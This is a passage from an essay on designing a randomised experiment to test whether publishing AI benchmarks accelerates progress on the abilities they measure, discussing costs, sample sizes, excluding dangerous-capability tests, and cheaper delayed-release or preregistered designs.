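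A neutral laboratory would offer better protection. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST, the US standards agency, tests face recognition software from every vendor in the same environment, on images it often keeps secret even after the evaluation. Testing the leading AI models this way would require their developers to let an outside body run them.

Randomising doesn't prevent interference between abilities either, so the estimated effect could still be too small or too large. To reduce interference, the team could pair distant abilities, or treat all the mathematics tests as one unit and publish or seal them together. But distant abilities are harder to match, and larger units mean there are fewer to randomise. With either remedy, the team would still miss new investment that raised scores on everything.

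The whole project would be costly because it needs 64 × 800 = 51,200 questions, about 20 times as many as the public version of Humanity's Last Exam. Alternative formats and model runs would add to the cost. Cooperation also takes time. King and colleagues spent three years negotiating with outlets and running trials before starting an 18-month experiment.

### Which tests belong in the lottery?

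The team shouldn't randomly decide whether to release a test of whether models can help design a pathogen. Publishing it might help developers, or people with worse intentions, improve that ability, while keeping it entirely secret might deprive governments of a warning. The team could instead share such tests privately with government institutes and exclude them from the experiment. The result would then apply only to ordinary abilities, and developers might respond differently to tests of dangerous ones.

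King and colleagues avoided a similar problem by randomising only the timing of stories whose publication date didn't matter to the outlets. Benchmark builders could likewise include in the experiment only tests they have no strong reason to publish or withhold.

The experiment might also cause some of the acceleration it is meant to measure. If the team writes all 64 benchmarks for the experiment, releasing half of them gives developers 32 new targets, and anyone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous would have to weigh that against the value of the result. If builders were going to publish all 64 anyway, sealing half gives developers fewer targets than they would otherwise have had.

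### Cheaper versions

Randomising the release date would avoid most of the cost of writing benchmarks, and every benchmark would eventually be released. Groups that already plan to publish could put their finished benchmarks into matched pairs and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to release immediately and which to release a year later. Each group would also have to keep some questions secret permanently.

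A one-year delay is long enough in the example, even though the effect takes nine months to appear. Developers would also take nine months to respond to the second benchmark, so its secret questions remain a fair comparison until month 21. By then the first benchmark is 0.3 logits ahead, and 32 pairs are again enough. A six-month delay would produce a lead of only 0.15 logits and require 126 pairs. The comparison stays fair after the second release only for responses that take nine months to appear. Memorised answers could raise scores within weeks of that release, so the researcher should measure their effect before it.

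Many academics would still object to delaying their benchmark by a year. Another group might publish a similar test first, and the best score on their own might rise from 5% to 19% before it came out.

A single group could run a simpler study, an interrupted time series, and preregister it by publishing the analysis plan before it has any results. The plan would fix the release date, the lag, the rule for choosing models and the placebo dates. The group would also write a second benchmark, keep it sealed as a comparison, and deposit its description with a third party so that developers don't learn what it tests.

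Preregistration stops the researcher from choosing the analysis with the most striking result, but it doesn't make the two benchmarks comparable. If the group publishes the test of the more fashionable skill, that skill might have improved faster anyway. The result would also be very imprecise. With a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, the 95% confidence interval from one pair extends about 1.2 logits in each direction.

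Ten groups using the same plan could together detect an effect of about 0.5 logits if their choices of what to publish didn't bias the result. Each group could remove that bias with almost no extra work by writing two benchmarks it would be equally happy to publish and tossing a coin to decide which one to release. Each group would then contribute one pair to the full experiment, so about 32 groups could complete it without any of them writing all 64 benchmarks.
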